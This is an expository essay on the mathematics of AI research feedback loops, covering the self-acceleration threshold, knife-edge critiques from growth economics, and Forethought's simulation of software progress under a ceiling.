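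Below the threshold, a steady exponential rate lasts only as long as the growth in outside inputs that supports it, and no outside input can grow exponentially forever. Cunningham and colleagues list electric power, capital and the growth of the wider economy as possible limits on computing power. If computing power stopped growing after g had settled at g*, the fixed-input formula would apply from then on, with g* as the new starting rate. The growth rate would halve after 1/(λn), which is ten months in this example, and halve again over the next twenty.

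### What growing inputs do at and above the threshold

At exactly r = 1, ε is zero and the growth-rate equation reduces to (dg/dt)/g = λn. The growth rate itself then grows exponentially, so A is doubly exponential:

g(t) = g₀e^(λnt)

A(t) = A₀ exp[(g₀/(λn))(e^(λnt) − 1)]

There is no blow-up time, but the acceleration is extreme. If software starts out improving at a rate of one doubling a year, λ is 1 and computing power grows 3.3-fold a year, the software improves 3.8-fold in the first year, 82-fold in the second and about two-million-fold in the third. With fixed computing power, it would keep doubling every year.

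Above the threshold, both terms of the equation are positive, and growing inputs bring the blow-up forward. Rewriting the equation for the reciprocal gives

d(1/g)/dt = −λn(1/g) − ε

Solving this and finding the moment at which 1/g reaches zero gives

t* = (1/(λn)) ln(1 + λn/(εg₀))

As n shrinks towards zero, this becomes 1/(εg₀), the blow-up date with fixed inputs. How much the date moves depends on the size of the outside push, λn, relative to the loop's own initial acceleration, εg₀. In the earlier example, with ε at 0.5 and a starting growth rate of 0.05 per month, the blow-up came after 40 months. If λ is 1 and computing power grows 3.3-fold a year, it comes after 16 months. Growth starts much faster in Eth and Davidson's r = 3 example, which leaves less time for new chips to add to it, so the blow-up moves only from 81 days to about 72.

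Growing inputs matter most when r is only slightly above one. If ε is 0.05 instead of 0.5 in the 40-month example, the blow-up comes after 400 months with fixed inputs, but after 37 months if computing power grows 3.3-fold a year and λ is 1. With growing inputs, t* rises with the logarithm of 1/ε instead of in proportion to 1/ε. A forecast that leaves out the growth of computing power can therefore be wrong by decades for a loop near the threshold.

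### How the long-run rate rises near the threshold

Below the threshold, the long-run growth rate has 1 − r in its denominator, so as r increases toward 1, the rate rises slowly at first and then without limit.

| r | Software doublings for each doubling of computing power | Long-run software improvement per year, computing power growing 3.3-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.43 | 1.7-fold |
| 0.5 | 1 | 3.3-fold |
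| 0.7 | 2.3 | 16-fold |
| 0.8 | 4 | 120-fold |
| 0.9 | 9 | 46,000-fold |

Software would probably reach some limit before its growth settled at the rate in the last row, so that row is not a realistic forecast. Growth can also take a long time to settle. With r at 0.9, λ at 0.3 and software initially doubling every six months, after almost two years software would still be growing at a pace that doubles it every 3.4 months, although the final doubling time is about 23 days. But the table shows that moving r from 0.8 to 0.9 matters far more than moving it from 0.3 to 0.4, and that a loop can have very fast steady growth without crossing the threshold.

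The same arithmetic helps to explain a result in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026). Its model covers the whole economy, with separate research sectors that improve one another's productivity. Better technology in one sector speeds up research in others, and higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive, meaning faster than exponential, if these two feedbacks together outweigh the rising difficulty of finding ideas.

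Davidson, Halperin and colleagues set out the calibration in *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a column about the paper. In the model, whether growth becomes explosive depends only on labour's share of income, the returns to research in each technology sector and the share of tasks that AI performs. They take the returns from Bloom and colleagues and from a 2024 study of language models by Anson Ho and co-authors. If AI performs the same share of tasks in every sector, the long-run growth rate of output doubles when that share reaches 8 per cent, and growth becomes explosive at 13 per cent.

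Growth follows the same pattern with a single loop. Let L be the loop's strength, the number of doublings of research effort that one initial doubling produces after one trip round it. In the fully automated software model, L equals r. The loop multiplies long-run growth by 1 + L + L² + ..., or 1/(1 − L). If L rose in proportion to the share of automated tasks and reached 1 at 13 per cent automation, growth would double at 6.5 per cent, quadruple at 9.75 per cent and rise tenfold at 11.7 per cent. Davidson and colleagues put the doubling at 8 per cent, so their interlocking loops do not strengthen in proportion to automation. In both versions, most of the increase in growth comes close to the threshold.

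Automating a task in hardware research moves the economy about ten times as far toward explosive growth as automating a task in the production of final goods. Davidson and colleagues attribute this to diminishing returns having historically been much milder in hardware. In the Forethought article, Eth and Davidson cite an earlier estimate by Davidson that each doubling of cumulative research spending had halved the cost of computing about seven times, but they say this may be somewhat too high.

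Davidson and colleagues' model also differs from the r = 0.7 example in treating growth in computing power as part of the feedback loop rather than as an outside input. Higher output pays for more chips, so this growth helps determine whether the economy is above the threshold. A forecaster who treats all growth in computing power as external when AI revenue pays for some of it will underestimate the strength of the loop.

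In these models, the outside input that sustains long-run growth is usually the human workforce, which grows slowly. In the single-loop equation with λ at 1, if the workforce grows at one per cent a year, 1/g takes 69 years to move halfway from its initial value to its final value. An economy that also accumulates capital and chips would follow a different path, but even if automation doubles long-run growth, the doubling may not appear within a few years.

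Explosive growth can arrive sooner. In a simulation that Davidson and colleagues calibrated to trends in AI progress, output becomes infinite within six years if software research is fully automated and other sectors are 5 per cent automated. Neither this simulation nor the 8 and 13 per cent thresholds account for bottlenecks. In both, abundant AI labour in some tasks can keep raising output, however slowly the tasks that only people can do improve. If those human tasks hold back the rest, each additional AI worker adds less than the last, and the feedback loop weakens as AI labour accumulates. An economy could then cross the 13 per cent line and later fall back below the self-acceleration threshold. Davidson and colleagues find that growth can still be explosive if AI takes over new tasks quickly enough to offset this.

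## Growth at exactly the threshold and the knife-edge critique

When returns to research equal exactly one and outside inputs stay fixed, the excess exponent ε is zero, and A drops out of the right-hand side of g = kA^ε. The growth rate keeps its starting value g₀, and software grows exponentially:

A(t) = A₀e^(g₀t)

At exactly the threshold, software grows as e^(g₀t), so every doubling takes 0.69/g₀. The solution on either side of the threshold, (1 − εg₀t)^(−1/ε), approaches the same formula as ε shrinks towards zero. In the Forethought toy model of AI researchers writing papers, growth is at the threshold when each doubling requires exactly twice as many papers as the one before. The number of researchers also doubles each time, so every doubling takes two months, and software improves 64-fold in the first year and again in the second.

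At the threshold, a loop with λ and β both at 1 follows the same path as a loop with both at 0.3 if they start at the same growth rate. The value of λ matters only if outside inputs change. Because k = θc^λ, doubling computing power once permanently multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ. Software that had doubled every six months would then double every three months if λ is 1, or every 4.9 months if λ is 0.3. Below the threshold, the same doubling of computing power would speed up growth only temporarily, because the software would reach the harder problems sooner.

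All this depends on λ and β being exactly equal, and there is no obvious reason why they should be. Growth economists call this a knife-edge condition, meaning that a parameter must take one exact value and any deviation changes the kind of growth. They have argued since the 1990s about whether a model may rely on such a condition.

### An exponent of exactly one

Paul Romer's 1990 model, in which economic growth comes from deliberate research, sets λ to 1 and β to 0. Growth economists usually write φ for 1 − β, the exponent on A in the research equation, so Romer's model has φ = 1. With a constant number of researchers, growth is steady when φ is 1. It would fade towards zero if φ were 0.9, and knowledge would become infinite in finite time if φ were 1.1.

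The software threshold is the same mathematical condition as Romer's, but it falls at a different value of β because the researchers in Romer's model are people, whose number does not depend on A. In the automated loop, AI labour adds λ to the exponent on A, so a loop with Romer's β of 0 would be well above the threshold.

Other growth models assume the exact value in other equations. Growiec (2010), in *Knife-edge conditions in the modeling of long-run growth regularities*, lists the quantities that economists have put into the equation dX/dt = αX^φ with φ set to 1, including physical capital, human capital (people's skills), productivity and population. Economists have often chosen this value for the result it produces. Horii (2024), in *Non-Exponential Growth Theory*, quotes Robert Lucas recommending an exponent of one for human capital because "it exhibits sustained per capita income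 growth".

### The objections of Solow and Jones

Robert Solow, whose 1956 model had become the standard account of growth, objected to models that assume exactly constant returns to capital, so that ten per cent more capital always yields ten per cent more output. These models define capital broadly, to include skills and even knowledge. Lucas had already pointed out that slightly diminishing returns would end permanent growth. Solow (1994), in *Perspectives on Growth Theory*, showed that slightly increasing returns would be just as damaging, because growth would keep accelerating.

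Suppose people invest a fixed share s of output, and a capital stock of K produces output of K^(1+h). Capital then grows at the rate sK^h, which has the same form as g = kA^ε, with capital in place of software and h in place of ε. For any h above zero, output becomes infinite in finite time. Solow estimated that this would take about 200 years for a country like France if h is 0.05. He concluded that these models work only if returns are exactly constant, and that anyone who expects this must "believe in the tooth fairy".

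Growiec corrects one slip in Solow's argument. Solow wrote that capital becomes infinite in finite time whenever its growth rate rises with the capital stock, but in some equations the growth rate rises forever while capital stays finite at every date. A footnote in Solow's article gives the correct condition, and every power of K with an exponent above one meets it, so his conclusion about the exponent stands.

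Jones objected to Romer's model in 1995 on empirical grounds. If φ is 1, growth is proportional to the number of researchers, so a country that doubles its research staff should double its growth rate. Rich countries had greatly increased their numbers of scientists over several decades, but their growth had stayed roughly steady. Similarly, under Romer's equation, the 18-fold increase in chip researchers that Bloom and colleagues calculated would have made chip density double 18 times as fast, but it only kept the doubling time steady. Horii quotes Jones as calling φ = 1 a "completely arbitrary degree of increasing returns". According to Horii, Jones considered zero the most natural value, though φ could be higher if past discoveries give researchers better tools, or lower if the easy ideas run out.

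In Jones's alternative, steady growth comes from a growing population. His model has β above zero, but the research staff grows at the same rate n as the population, so the growth rate of knowledge settles at rn. This does not require an exact value of β, because growth returns to rn on its own. If knowledge grows faster than rn, the difficulty of research rises faster than the extra staff can offset, and growth slows.

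The disadvantage is that growth in living standards eventually stops if the population stops growing. Dalgaard and Kreiner (2003) began from this worry in *Endogenous Growth*, citing United Nations projections that the G7 countries would have about as many people in 2050 as in 1998. In Romer's model, living standards can keep growing with a constant population, so the disputed exponent determines whether lasting growth requires a growing population.

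### Growiec's theorem

Jones's model also depends on an exact parameter value, because population grows exponentially only if dL/dt = nL, where the exponent on L is exactly one. In *Growth and Ideas* (2004), Jones accepts that every model of sustained exponential growth needs such a condition. The remaining question is which equation can most plausibly contain it. Jones had argued in 2003 for the population equation, on the grounds that people reproduce in proportion to their number. Solow replied that birth rates can depend on population size, and that social and environmental limits often make population follow an S-shaped curve. Growiec, who recounts this exchange, also cites two later empirical studies that favour putting the exact value back in the equation for knowledge.

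In 2007 Growiec proved that every model of exponential growth requires a knife-edge condition. He defines a condition as knife-edge if the set of parameter values that satisfy it has an "empty interior", which means that arbitrarily close to every value that satisfies the condition are others that don't. The condition r = 1 fits this definition, but r > 1 does not, because if r is 1.5, for example, every value sufficiently close to it is also above 1.

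His theorem applies to models made of differential equations that do not refer to the calendar date. Under the theorem, the models that can produce exactly a pattern of growth chosen in advance, such as exponential growth, form a set with an empty interior among all sufficiently smooth models.

The proof in his 2010 paper is short. It represents the model as F = 0, where F combines the variables and their rates of change. If the model produces the chosen path, F is zero at every moment along it. Adding a nonzero constant δ to F, however small, makes the new expression equal δ along that path, so the path does not solve the modified model. Every model that produces the pattern therefore has others arbitrarily close to it that do not.

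The theorem is less damaging than it sounds. Adding a constant δ to the software equation at the threshold gives dA/dt = g₀A + δ, so the growth rate becomes g₀ + δ/A. Growth is no longer exactly exponential, but δ/A shrinks as software improves and the growth rate approaches g₀, so a forecaster would not notice the difference.

Growiec therefore proves the stronger result that, for any model in which some quantity X grows without limit, adding a suitable small term changes the kind of growth. If X does not become infinite in finite time in the original model, a small multiple of X² is enough. A positive multiple makes X infinite in finite time, and a negative one keeps X below some ceiling.

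Suppose that the level of software, A, starts at 1 and doubles once a year at the threshold, and add one-millionth of A² to dA/dt, with time measured in years. After ten years A is about 1,026 instead of 1,024, and after 19.4 years it becomes infinite. If the extra term is negative instead, A levels off at about 690,000. Nobody could tell the three cases apart by measuring A during the first decade.

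### Other kinds of growth need exact conditions too

One possible response is to stop requiring exponential growth and allow more flexible patterns, such as the "regular" growth that Groth and colleagues studied, which software follows below the threshold with fixed inputs. In 2010 Growiec extended his theorem to every sufficiently smooth pattern that a modeller fixes in advance, including regular, S-shaped logistic and double-exponential growth.

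Each generalisation relaxes one exact condition but introduces another. Exponential growth requires a constant growth rate. Regular growth lets the rate fall, but its percentage rate of decline must stay exactly proportional to the growth rate. Relaxing that proportionality gives a new family of paths that depends on a further exact condition. Growiec explains that each step frees one of the infinitely many dimensions of the space of possible models.

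He illustrates this with depreciation. If regular growth also involves a constant percentage loss, however small, the quantity approaches a ceiling instead of growing forever. The same would happen to software in Eth and Davidson's fixed-hardware example with an r of 0.7 if it lost one per cent of its efficiency every month because the code deteriorated. The software could never become more than about 28,000 times better than at the start, though it would still improve 43-fold in the first year, compared with 46-fold without the loss.

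Rejecting every forecast that depends on an exact condition would rule out the standard paths below the threshold as well as the one at it. Under the equation g = kA^ε, however, growth slows for every r below 1 and accelerates for every r above 1. A small error in r therefore usually doesn't change whether growth slows or accelerates, but if r is assumed to be exactly 1, any error means that growth is not constant. The case against constant growth is strong if the equation is right and weaker if the equation is in doubt.

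### Whether a knife-edge condition discredits a model

Jonathan Temple, whose 2003 article Growiec quotes, thinks economists should not reject models on this ground. He regards restrictive assumptions as useful because they remove matters "not directly relevant to the problem at hand". On this view, assuming exponential growth makes some other question easier to study, and the model's behavior in the infinitely long run does not matter for that purpose.

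The two software examples support Temple for short forecasts. The extra term changed the level of software by less than 0.2 per cent over ten years, and the monthly loss changed the first year's improvement by about 7 per cent. Growiec counters that a term with a higher power than A² can bring the blow-up as close as one likes. That is true mathematically, but a forecaster would need some reason to include such a term in a model of software research.

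Growiec considers three views compatible with his theorems and does not choose among them. The first is Temple's. The second is that exact conditions are unavoidable and so are poor grounds for criticism. The third is that all models designed to reproduce a smooth overall trend are flawed, and that economists should instead build up from data on individual firms and people. He writes that the choice depends partly on whether the divergence would appear in 5 years or in 555, which his theorems do not determine.

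### Two ways round the condition

Dalgaard and Kreiner point out that for steady growth in the long run, it is enough for the growth rate to approach a positive constant as knowledge accumulates. The exponent does not have to be exactly one at every level of knowledge. Along the way, returns to knowledge can be diminishing or increasing, or can alternate between the two.

Their example is a research equation in which existing knowledge and researchers can replace each other to some degree. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, which is high when one input easily replaces the other. With a constant number of researchers, the long-run result depends on whether the elasticity is above or below one. Suppose it is 2 and growth starts at 8 per cent a year. If the long-run rate is 2 per cent, growth slows to 2.4 per cent by the time knowledge has increased a hundredfold. If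 the elasticity is 0.5 and growth starts at 1 per cent, a hundredfold increase in knowledge reduces it to 0.02 per cent, and it keeps falling towards zero.

The standard research equation, in which E and A each carry a fixed exponent, corresponds to an elasticity of exactly one. Dalgaard and Kreiner see no particular reason to believe that value either, so Jones's model also depends on a special case. They doubt that economists will ever measure the elasticity.

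Dalgaard and Kreiner's solution has the awkward consequence that, in the example with an elasticity of 2, knowledge would keep growing by 2 per cent a year even with no researchers. The solution is also of limited use for software, because they exclude explosive growth by assumption before they argue that the growth rate settles at a constant. Whether growth becomes explosive is the question at issue when AI does the research.

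Horii questions whether exponential growth needs explaining. Income per person in the United States has grown at a remarkably steady rate since about 1830. Statisticians measure this growth by comparing the output of many products in adjacent years using one set of prices, then multiplying the yearly growth rates together. Horii shows that this method can produce steady measured growth forever even if no product's quantity, quality or variety grows exponentially. For this to happen, new products must keep arriving, each must become cheaper relative to newer ones as it ages, and people must spend only a limited share of their money on very old products.

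In a simple illustration, every product stays on sale for 20 years. Its quality-adjusted price halves smoothly over that time while people spend the same amount on it each year, so the quantity sold doubles. A new product then replaces it. The economy makes the same quantity of products of each age every year, but measured output grows by 3.5 per cent a year because each year's comparison counts the rising sales of products already on the market. Horii acknowledges that growth measured this way need not bring a similar improvement in welfare.

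The software level A measures a definite quantity, the amount of useful work that fixed hardware can do, so Horii's argument does not change the solution at r = 1. But it could matter for forecasters' data, because an index that links each new model to the last through a changing set of tests could rise at a steady percentage even if no single ability grew exponentially.

### What the critique means for software

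Growth theorists looked for an exact value because they had a long record of steady growth to explain. Steady growth in software gives no similar reason to expect an r of exactly 1, because growing research inputs can produce it at other values of r. Suppose people do the research and software has doubled every six months for years. That record fits an r of 0.7 if research effort doubled every 4.2 months, an r of 1 if it doubled every six months, and an r of 1.4 if it doubled every 8.4 months.

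The critique counts against using constant exponential growth as the default forecast when inputs are fixed. If a forecaster's uncertainty about r is spread smoothly over a range of values, the probability that r is exactly 1 is zero. Epoch AI mentions this case in a footnote, calling it the "knife-edged scenario", and the rest of its article deals only with acceleration and deceleration.

But the critique does not show whether the loop is more likely to be above or below the threshold. Jones's evidence that ideas get harder to find implies that β is above zero, but acceleration only requires β to be below λ. A β of 0.5 puts the loop above the threshold if λ is 1 and below it if λ is 0.3. His evidence therefore counts against Romer's model but is consistent with either outcome for software.

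A value of exactly 1 may also be less improbable than it seems. Ord argues that this kind of reasoning depends mostly on assuming a power law. If researchers are sure that dA/dt equals kA raised to some power, and unsure only about the power, any exact value looks extremely unlikely. But researchers who are also unsure about the form of the equation can give some probability to a form that produces the same growth without fine-tuning. Ord makes this point in defence of a different equation, whose growth is slightly faster than exponential, but the same reasoning applies to exponential growth.

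Growth is exponential in at least one simple case, where each AI researcher adds a fixed amount to A every month, regardless of how good the software already is. In this case λ = 1 and φ = 0, which Jones considered the most natural value of φ. Doubling the software then doubles both the number of researchers and the monthly gain, so r is exactly 1. The threshold is where research has constant returns to labour and existing software taken together, so a forecaster who saw a reason for constant returns could give r = 1 a real probability.

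Assuming that the loop is exactly at the threshold would require a good reason. A software improvement may well raise efficiency by a percentage instead of a fixed amount, which would raise φ. Any crowding among researchers would lower λ and put the loop below the threshold. Ord concedes a similar weakness in his own equation, which could easily fail to hold if there were crowding or a shortage of easy ideas.

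### Holding growth at a constant rate

An exact balance does not require luck if something adjusts to maintain it. Solow's example is the growth models of Roy Harrod and Evsey Domar from the 1930s and 1940s. In these models, an economy could avoid ever-rising unemployment or labour shortages only if the share of output invested, multiplied by the ratio of output to capital, equalled the growth rate of the labour force plus that of labour productivity. These four numbers had unrelated causes, so they could satisfy the condition only by luck. Solow's generation solved this problem by letting the ratio of output to capital vary, since firms use more machinery when labour becomes scarce and expensive.

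In the Forethought article, Eth and Davidson agree that an r of exactly 1 seems very unlikely at first sight, but they suggest two ways in which human decisions could keep the growth of AI software close to exponential anyway. People might put up barriers when progress seemed too fast and remove them when it seemed too slow, much as governments imposed lockdowns when COVID cases rose and relaxed them when cases fell. Or policymakers might aim for constant exponential growth to make AI capabilities increase more gradually. Ord lists a limit on the monthly increase in capability as one possible restriction on self-improvement. If that limit were a fixed percentage, capability would grow exponentially at that rate for as long as self-improvement kept reaching the limit.

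Computing power is one thing policymakers could adjust. To keep the growth rate of software, g = θc^λ A^ε, constant while the software level A rises, λ times the growth rate of research computing power c must equal −εg. Since ε = λ(1 − 1/r), λ cancels, and c must change by a factor of 2^(1/r − 1) each time A doubles.

| r | Change in research computing power for each doubling of software | Computing power after ten doublings, compared with the start |
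|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 35% increase | 20 times as much |
| 1 | none | the same |
| 1.2 | 11% cut | 31% |
| 1.5 | 21% cut | 10% |
| 3 | 37% cut | 1% |

Under such a policy, inputs are no longer fixed, and r does not change. Growth stays exponential because someone keeps changing c, and it would speed up or slow down again if they stopped. Above the threshold, the cuts would also become increasingly hard to enforce. With an r of 1.5, a developer whose software had improved about a thousandfold would have to keep 90 per cent of its original research computing power out of the loop, even though using it would make progress much faster.

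Policymakers could do this without knowing r by responding to the growth rate itself, but they would need to measure it quickly. Suppose that r is 1.5, λ is 1, the first doubling of software takes three months, and computing power stays fixed until someone intervenes. The next two doublings take about 2.4 and 1.9 months, after which the growth rate is twice its starting value. An authority that took seven months to notice and respond would have to halve the computing power at once to return growth to its original rate.

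## How slowly acceleration starts just above the threshold

When r is slightly above 1 and outside inputs stay fixed, the equation still gives a definite blow-up date, but growth stays close to exponential for a long time first. For example, if r is 1.05, λ is 1 and the first doubling takes one month, the twelfth doubling still takes about three weeks. By the end of that doubling, software is 4,000 times better than at the start. This close to the threshold, acceleration therefore matters only after software has improved a great deal, and real software may not have that much room to improve.

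### Two rules for fixed inputs

Since g/g₀ equals (A/A₀)^ε, the growth rate doubles only when A/A₀ reaches 2^(1/ε), after the software has doubled 1/ε times. Similarly, a tenfold rise in the growth rate takes 1/ε tenfold improvements in A.

The second rule, which comes from the solution for g(t), is that the growth rate first doubles exactly halfway through the time to blow-up, however small ε is.

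The table applies both rules to loops whose first doubling takes one month. In the first five rows λ is 1, so 1/ε is r/(r − 1).

| r | ε | Doublings of A before the growth rate doubles | Software improvement by then | Months until the growth rate doubles | Months until blow-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.33 | 3 | 8-fold | 2.4 | 4.8 |
| 1.2 | 0.17 | 6 | 64-fold | 4.6 | 9.2 |
| 1.1 | 0.091 | 11 | 2,000-fold | 8.2 | 16 |
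| 1.05 | 0.048 | 21 | 2-million-fold | 15 | 31 |
| 1.01 | 0.0099 | 101 | 10^30-fold | 73 | 146 |
| 1.2, with λ = 0.3 | 0.05 | 20 | million-fold | 15 | 29 |

As r falls from 1.5 to 1.01, the time to blow-up rises from about five months to about twelve years, and the software improvement needed to double the growth rate rises from 8-fold to more than 10³⁰-fold. The blow-up dates near the threshold therefore depend on software passing through levels that nobody expects it to reach, even though the dates look like ordinary forecasts.

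The last row keeps r at 1.2 but lowers λ to 0.3. The weaker response to effort raises the number of doublings from 6 to 20 and delays the blow-up from 9 months to 29. This loop behaves almost exactly like the one with r = 1.05 and λ = 1, because the two have nearly the same ε.

For any small ε, the blow-up time t* is 1.44/ε times the doubling time at the starting pace, because t* is 1/(εg₀) and that doubling time is 0.69/g₀. The blow-up therefore comes after about 29 of these doubling times when ε is 0.05, and after about 144 when ε is 0.01.

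These figures all assume fixed computing power. If computing power grows 3.3-fold a year, the blow-up in the last row comes after about 21 months instead of 29. At the start of that run, the extra computing power adds almost as much acceleration as the loop.

### Solow's two hundred years

Solow used the same arithmetic to estimate that a country would take 200 years to reach infinite output. He assumed that people invest a tenth of output, that the capital stock is worth about one year's output, and that output is proportional to capital to the power 1.05. Capital then initially grows at 10 per cent a year and ε is 0.05, so the time to infinite output is 1/(0.1 × 0.05), or 200 years.

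An exponent of 1.05 is only slightly above constant returns. Raising capital by 20 per cent raises output by a little over 21 per cent, instead of 20, and Solow thought economists might not be able to detect the difference in data. The date is also sensitive to the other assumptions. His formula multiplies the 200 years by the ratio of capital to output, so a country whose capital was worth three years' output would have 600 years.

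He nevertheless considered 200 years soon. Solow argued that for the blow-up to be a million years away, the exponent would have to be so close to 1 that nobody could ever tell it from 1. This was his answer to the defence one could make that every model breaks down eventually, so such a distant blow-up is no reason to reject one. With his other numbers, a million years requires an exponent of 1.00001. The time varies as 1/ε, so making it ten times longer requires an exponent ten times closer to 1. Any difference from 1 large enough to measure puts the blow-up within centuries, which is early for a model that is supposed to describe permanent growth.

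Someone living in that country would notice very little at first. After 20 years, a tenth of the time to blow-up has passed, so the growth rate has risen from 10 per cent to 10/0.9, or 11.1 per cent. The capital stock has grown 8.2-fold, compared with 7.4-fold under steady growth. An ordinary recession or a change in the saving rate could easily hide that difference. The growth rate does not reach 20 per cent until year 100, when the capital stock has grown about a millionfold.

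Forethought's central values for software also give an ε of 0.05, so software would follow the same curve on a different timescale. Slow acceleration in this model means that many doublings are needed, which may not take long in software. Capital growing at 10 per cent a year doubles in about seven years, and 29 doublings at that rate take 200 years. If software starts out doubling every month, 29 doublings take about two and a half years.

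### The band in which growth looks exponential

Growth is exactly exponential only if r is exactly 1, but a forecaster who cares about a limited number of doublings doesn't need an exact value. Over N doublings the growth rate changes by a factor of 2^(εN). It stays within a factor of 1.25 of its starting value, in either direction, if

|ε| ≤ 0.32/N

where 0.32 is the base-2 logarithm of 1.25. For a different tolerance, the logarithm of that tolerance takes its place. Dividing the limit on ε by λ and solving 1 − 1/r for r gives the band in terms of the returns to research:

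| Doublings of A | r if λ = 1 | r if λ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.94 to 1.07 | 0.82 to 1.27 |
| 10 | 0.97 to 1.03 | 0.90 to 1.12 |
| 20 | 0.98 to 1.02 | 0.95 to 1.06 |
| 40 | 0.99 to 1.01 | 0.97 to 1.03 |

At the upper edge of the band for ten doublings, software completes them in the time nine would take at the starting pace. At the lower edge, they take as long as 11.2 would at that pace. In both cases software improves about a thousandfold, and a forecast that assumed constant growth would get the time needed wrong by little more than a tenth.

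The band covers both sides of the threshold. With λ at 0.3, a loop with an r of 1.05 speeds up by 10 per cent over ten doublings, and a loop with an r of 0.95 slows down by 10 per cent. The two loops behave almost the same over those ten doublings, which are roughly a thousandfold improvement, although only the first leads to a blow-up in the equation.

The probability that r falls inside the band depends on the forecaster's uncertainty about r. Forethought uses a log-uniform distribution between 0.4 and 3.6, which gives equal probability to equal ratios. The probability that r falls inside the band for ten doublings is then about 10 per cent if λ is 0.3, and about 3 per cent if λ is 1. On these assumptions, roughly constant growth over a thousandfold improvement is therefore unlikely but not negligible. Over 40 doublings, the probability falls to between 1 and 3 per cent.

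### Adding a ceiling

The equation g = kA^ε has no upper limit. Ord points out that this comes from the choice of a power law, in which rising difficulty can slow progress but never stop it. More flexible equations easily produce a plateau.

Ord's list of possible ceilings starts with the limits of intelligence. Even a perfect reasoner would have to run experiments to learn about the world and could not predict chaotic systems far ahead. Lower ceilings come from what a given stock of resources can support, what silicon chips can do, and what neural networks can achieve with a given amount of computing power. Training data may also lack information about some subjects, particularly knowledge that people do not put into words. Progress may stall earlier still because of some weakness in the AI system that started the process. Ord warns against assuming that an intelligence explosion would end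 at the highest of these limits, or that every explosion would end at the same one.

For software on fixed chips, even a very distant ceiling can prevent most of the acceleration near the threshold. If ε stays constant until software reaches a ceiling M times its starting level, the growth rate can rise by a factor of at most M^ε. With 11 orders of magnitude of room and r at 1.2, that is 68-fold if λ is 1 but only 3.5-fold if λ is 0.3. If r is 1.05 and λ is 0.3, growth at the ceiling is just 44 per cent faster than at the start.

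Forethought estimates that training efficiency has room to improve by 6 to 16 orders of magnitude, starting from the first AI systems able to fully automate AI research. Training efficiency is how much capability a given amount of training computation yields. Forethought defines full automation as having the same effect as replacing every researcher with 30 equally able copies, each thinking 30 times as fast.

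For this estimate, Forethought assumes that training such a system takes 10^28 arithmetic operations and that a human brain performs the equivalent of 10^24 in 30 years of learning. Matching the efficiency of human learning would then reduce the operations needed by about four orders of magnitude, which Forethought widens to a range of two to six.

The second step is the gap between human learning and the best possible learning. The largest factor is that people may not live long enough to make full use of their brains, which have far more connections than the data they receive could train. Forethought estimates this factor at between 10 and 100,000. Better-chosen data, better learning algorithms and direct communication between AI systems contribute further gains. Multiplied together, the factors give 4 to 14 orders of magnitude, but Forethought lowers the upper figure to 10 because 14 seemed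 extremely high and some gains may overlap.

Much of this is guesswork, as Forethought says, because there is no precedent for gains on this scale. Cunningham and colleagues report that the training time needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, on a standard measure of text prediction fell 700-fold by 2026, or slightly less than three orders of magnitude in seven years. But this figure measures how efficiently developers can reproduce an old capability, whereas Forethought's ceiling concerns how much more capability the same computation could produce. The first kind of gain may run out sooner, since no method could train a capable system with almost no computation.

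### Forethought's simulation

Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden combined these estimates in a simulation for Forethought. Computing power stays fixed throughout. The simulation moves forward one doubling of software at a time and applies two rules after each:

next doubling time = 2^(λ(1/r − 1)) × current doubling time

next r = current r − r₀/D

The exponent in the first rule is −ε, as in the simple model. The second rule adds the ceiling, which is D doublings above the starting level. r starts at r₀ and falls by the same amount, r₀/D, with each doubling, so it reaches zero at the ceiling.

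The loop drops below the threshold long before that, when r falls to 1 after D(1 − 1/r₀) doublings. With Forethought's median r₀ of 1.2, this is one-sixth of the way to the ceiling, however high the ceiling is.

The midpoint of the range for the ceiling is 11 orders of magnitude, or 36.5 doublings, so r falls to 1 after about six doublings. If λ is 1, the shortest doubling time is 65 per cent of the starting value. But a λ of 1 is outside Forethought's range, which is 0.15 to 0.6 around a central net response of 0.3. At 0.3, the shortest doubling time is 88 per cent of the starting value, so growth is never more than 14 per cent faster than at the start. If r falls smoothly instead of in steps, the shortest doubling times are 69 per cent of the starting value for a λ of 1 and 89 per cent for 0.3.

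With Forethought's other central values, the first doubling takes 11.4 days. The eighth is the quickest, at 10 days, and begins about two and a half months after full automation. By the fourteenth, doublings take longer than the first did, and at the end of the year they take about six weeks. If r had stayed at 1.2, the same starting values would have led to a blow-up after 11 months.

Software doubles about 24 times in that first year, compared with 32 times at a constant 11.4 days per doubling. A loop that starts above the threshold can therefore make less progress in a year than one that stays exactly at it. Raising λ to 1 strengthens the early acceleration but also steepens the later slowdown, and software then doubles only 20 times.

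The result depends on how many doublings of software fit below the ceiling, which is uncertain. Forethought describes a conversion of four doublings for each order of magnitude, so 11 orders of magnitude of training efficiency would be 44 doublings. But it also estimates that one doubling of training efficiency is worth about two doublings of software, because more efficient training makes AI researchers more capable as well as cheaper. The same 11 orders of magnitude would then be 73 doublings of software.

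| Doublings of software below the ceiling | Doublings before r reaches 1 | Shortest doubling time, compared with the first | Doublings in the first year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36.5 | 6 | 88% | 24 |
| 44 | 7 | 86% | 26 |
| 73 | 12 | 79% | 33 |

All three rows use an r₀ of 1.2 and a λ of 0.3. Doubling the room raises the fastest growth from 14 to 27 per cent above the starting rate, which is still a modest acceleration. The total for the year changes more, but even in the last row it only just exceeds the 32 doublings that constant growth would produce.

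The starting value of r matters much more. The next table goes back to 36.5 doublings of room and keeps λ at 0.3.

| Starting r | Doublings before r reaches 1 | Fastest growth, compared with the start |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 3 | 1.04 times |
| 1.2 | 6 | 1.14 times |
| 1.5 | 12 | 1.7 times |
| 2 | 18 | 3.4 times |
| 3.6 | 26 | 17 times |

In this version of the model, r must start at about 1.6 or higher for the growth rate ever to double. About 36 per cent of Forethought's distribution for r lies above that value, compared with 58 per cent above 1. A forecaster who reports only the chance that r exceeds 1 would therefore include many runs in which growth hardly speeds up.

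### What the simulation predicts

Forethought ran the model many times, drawing each parameter at random from its range, and reports how often software alone produces several years of AI progress in a short period. A year of progress means a year at the recent pace, and Forethought attributes half of that progress to software and half to computing power. Producing three years of overall progress from software alone therefore requires six years' worth of software improvement.

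The simulation gives a 57 per cent chance of at least three years of progress within one year, and an 18 per cent chance of at least ten. Forethought advises against taking more than one significant figure seriously, and rounds these to 60 and 20 per cent.

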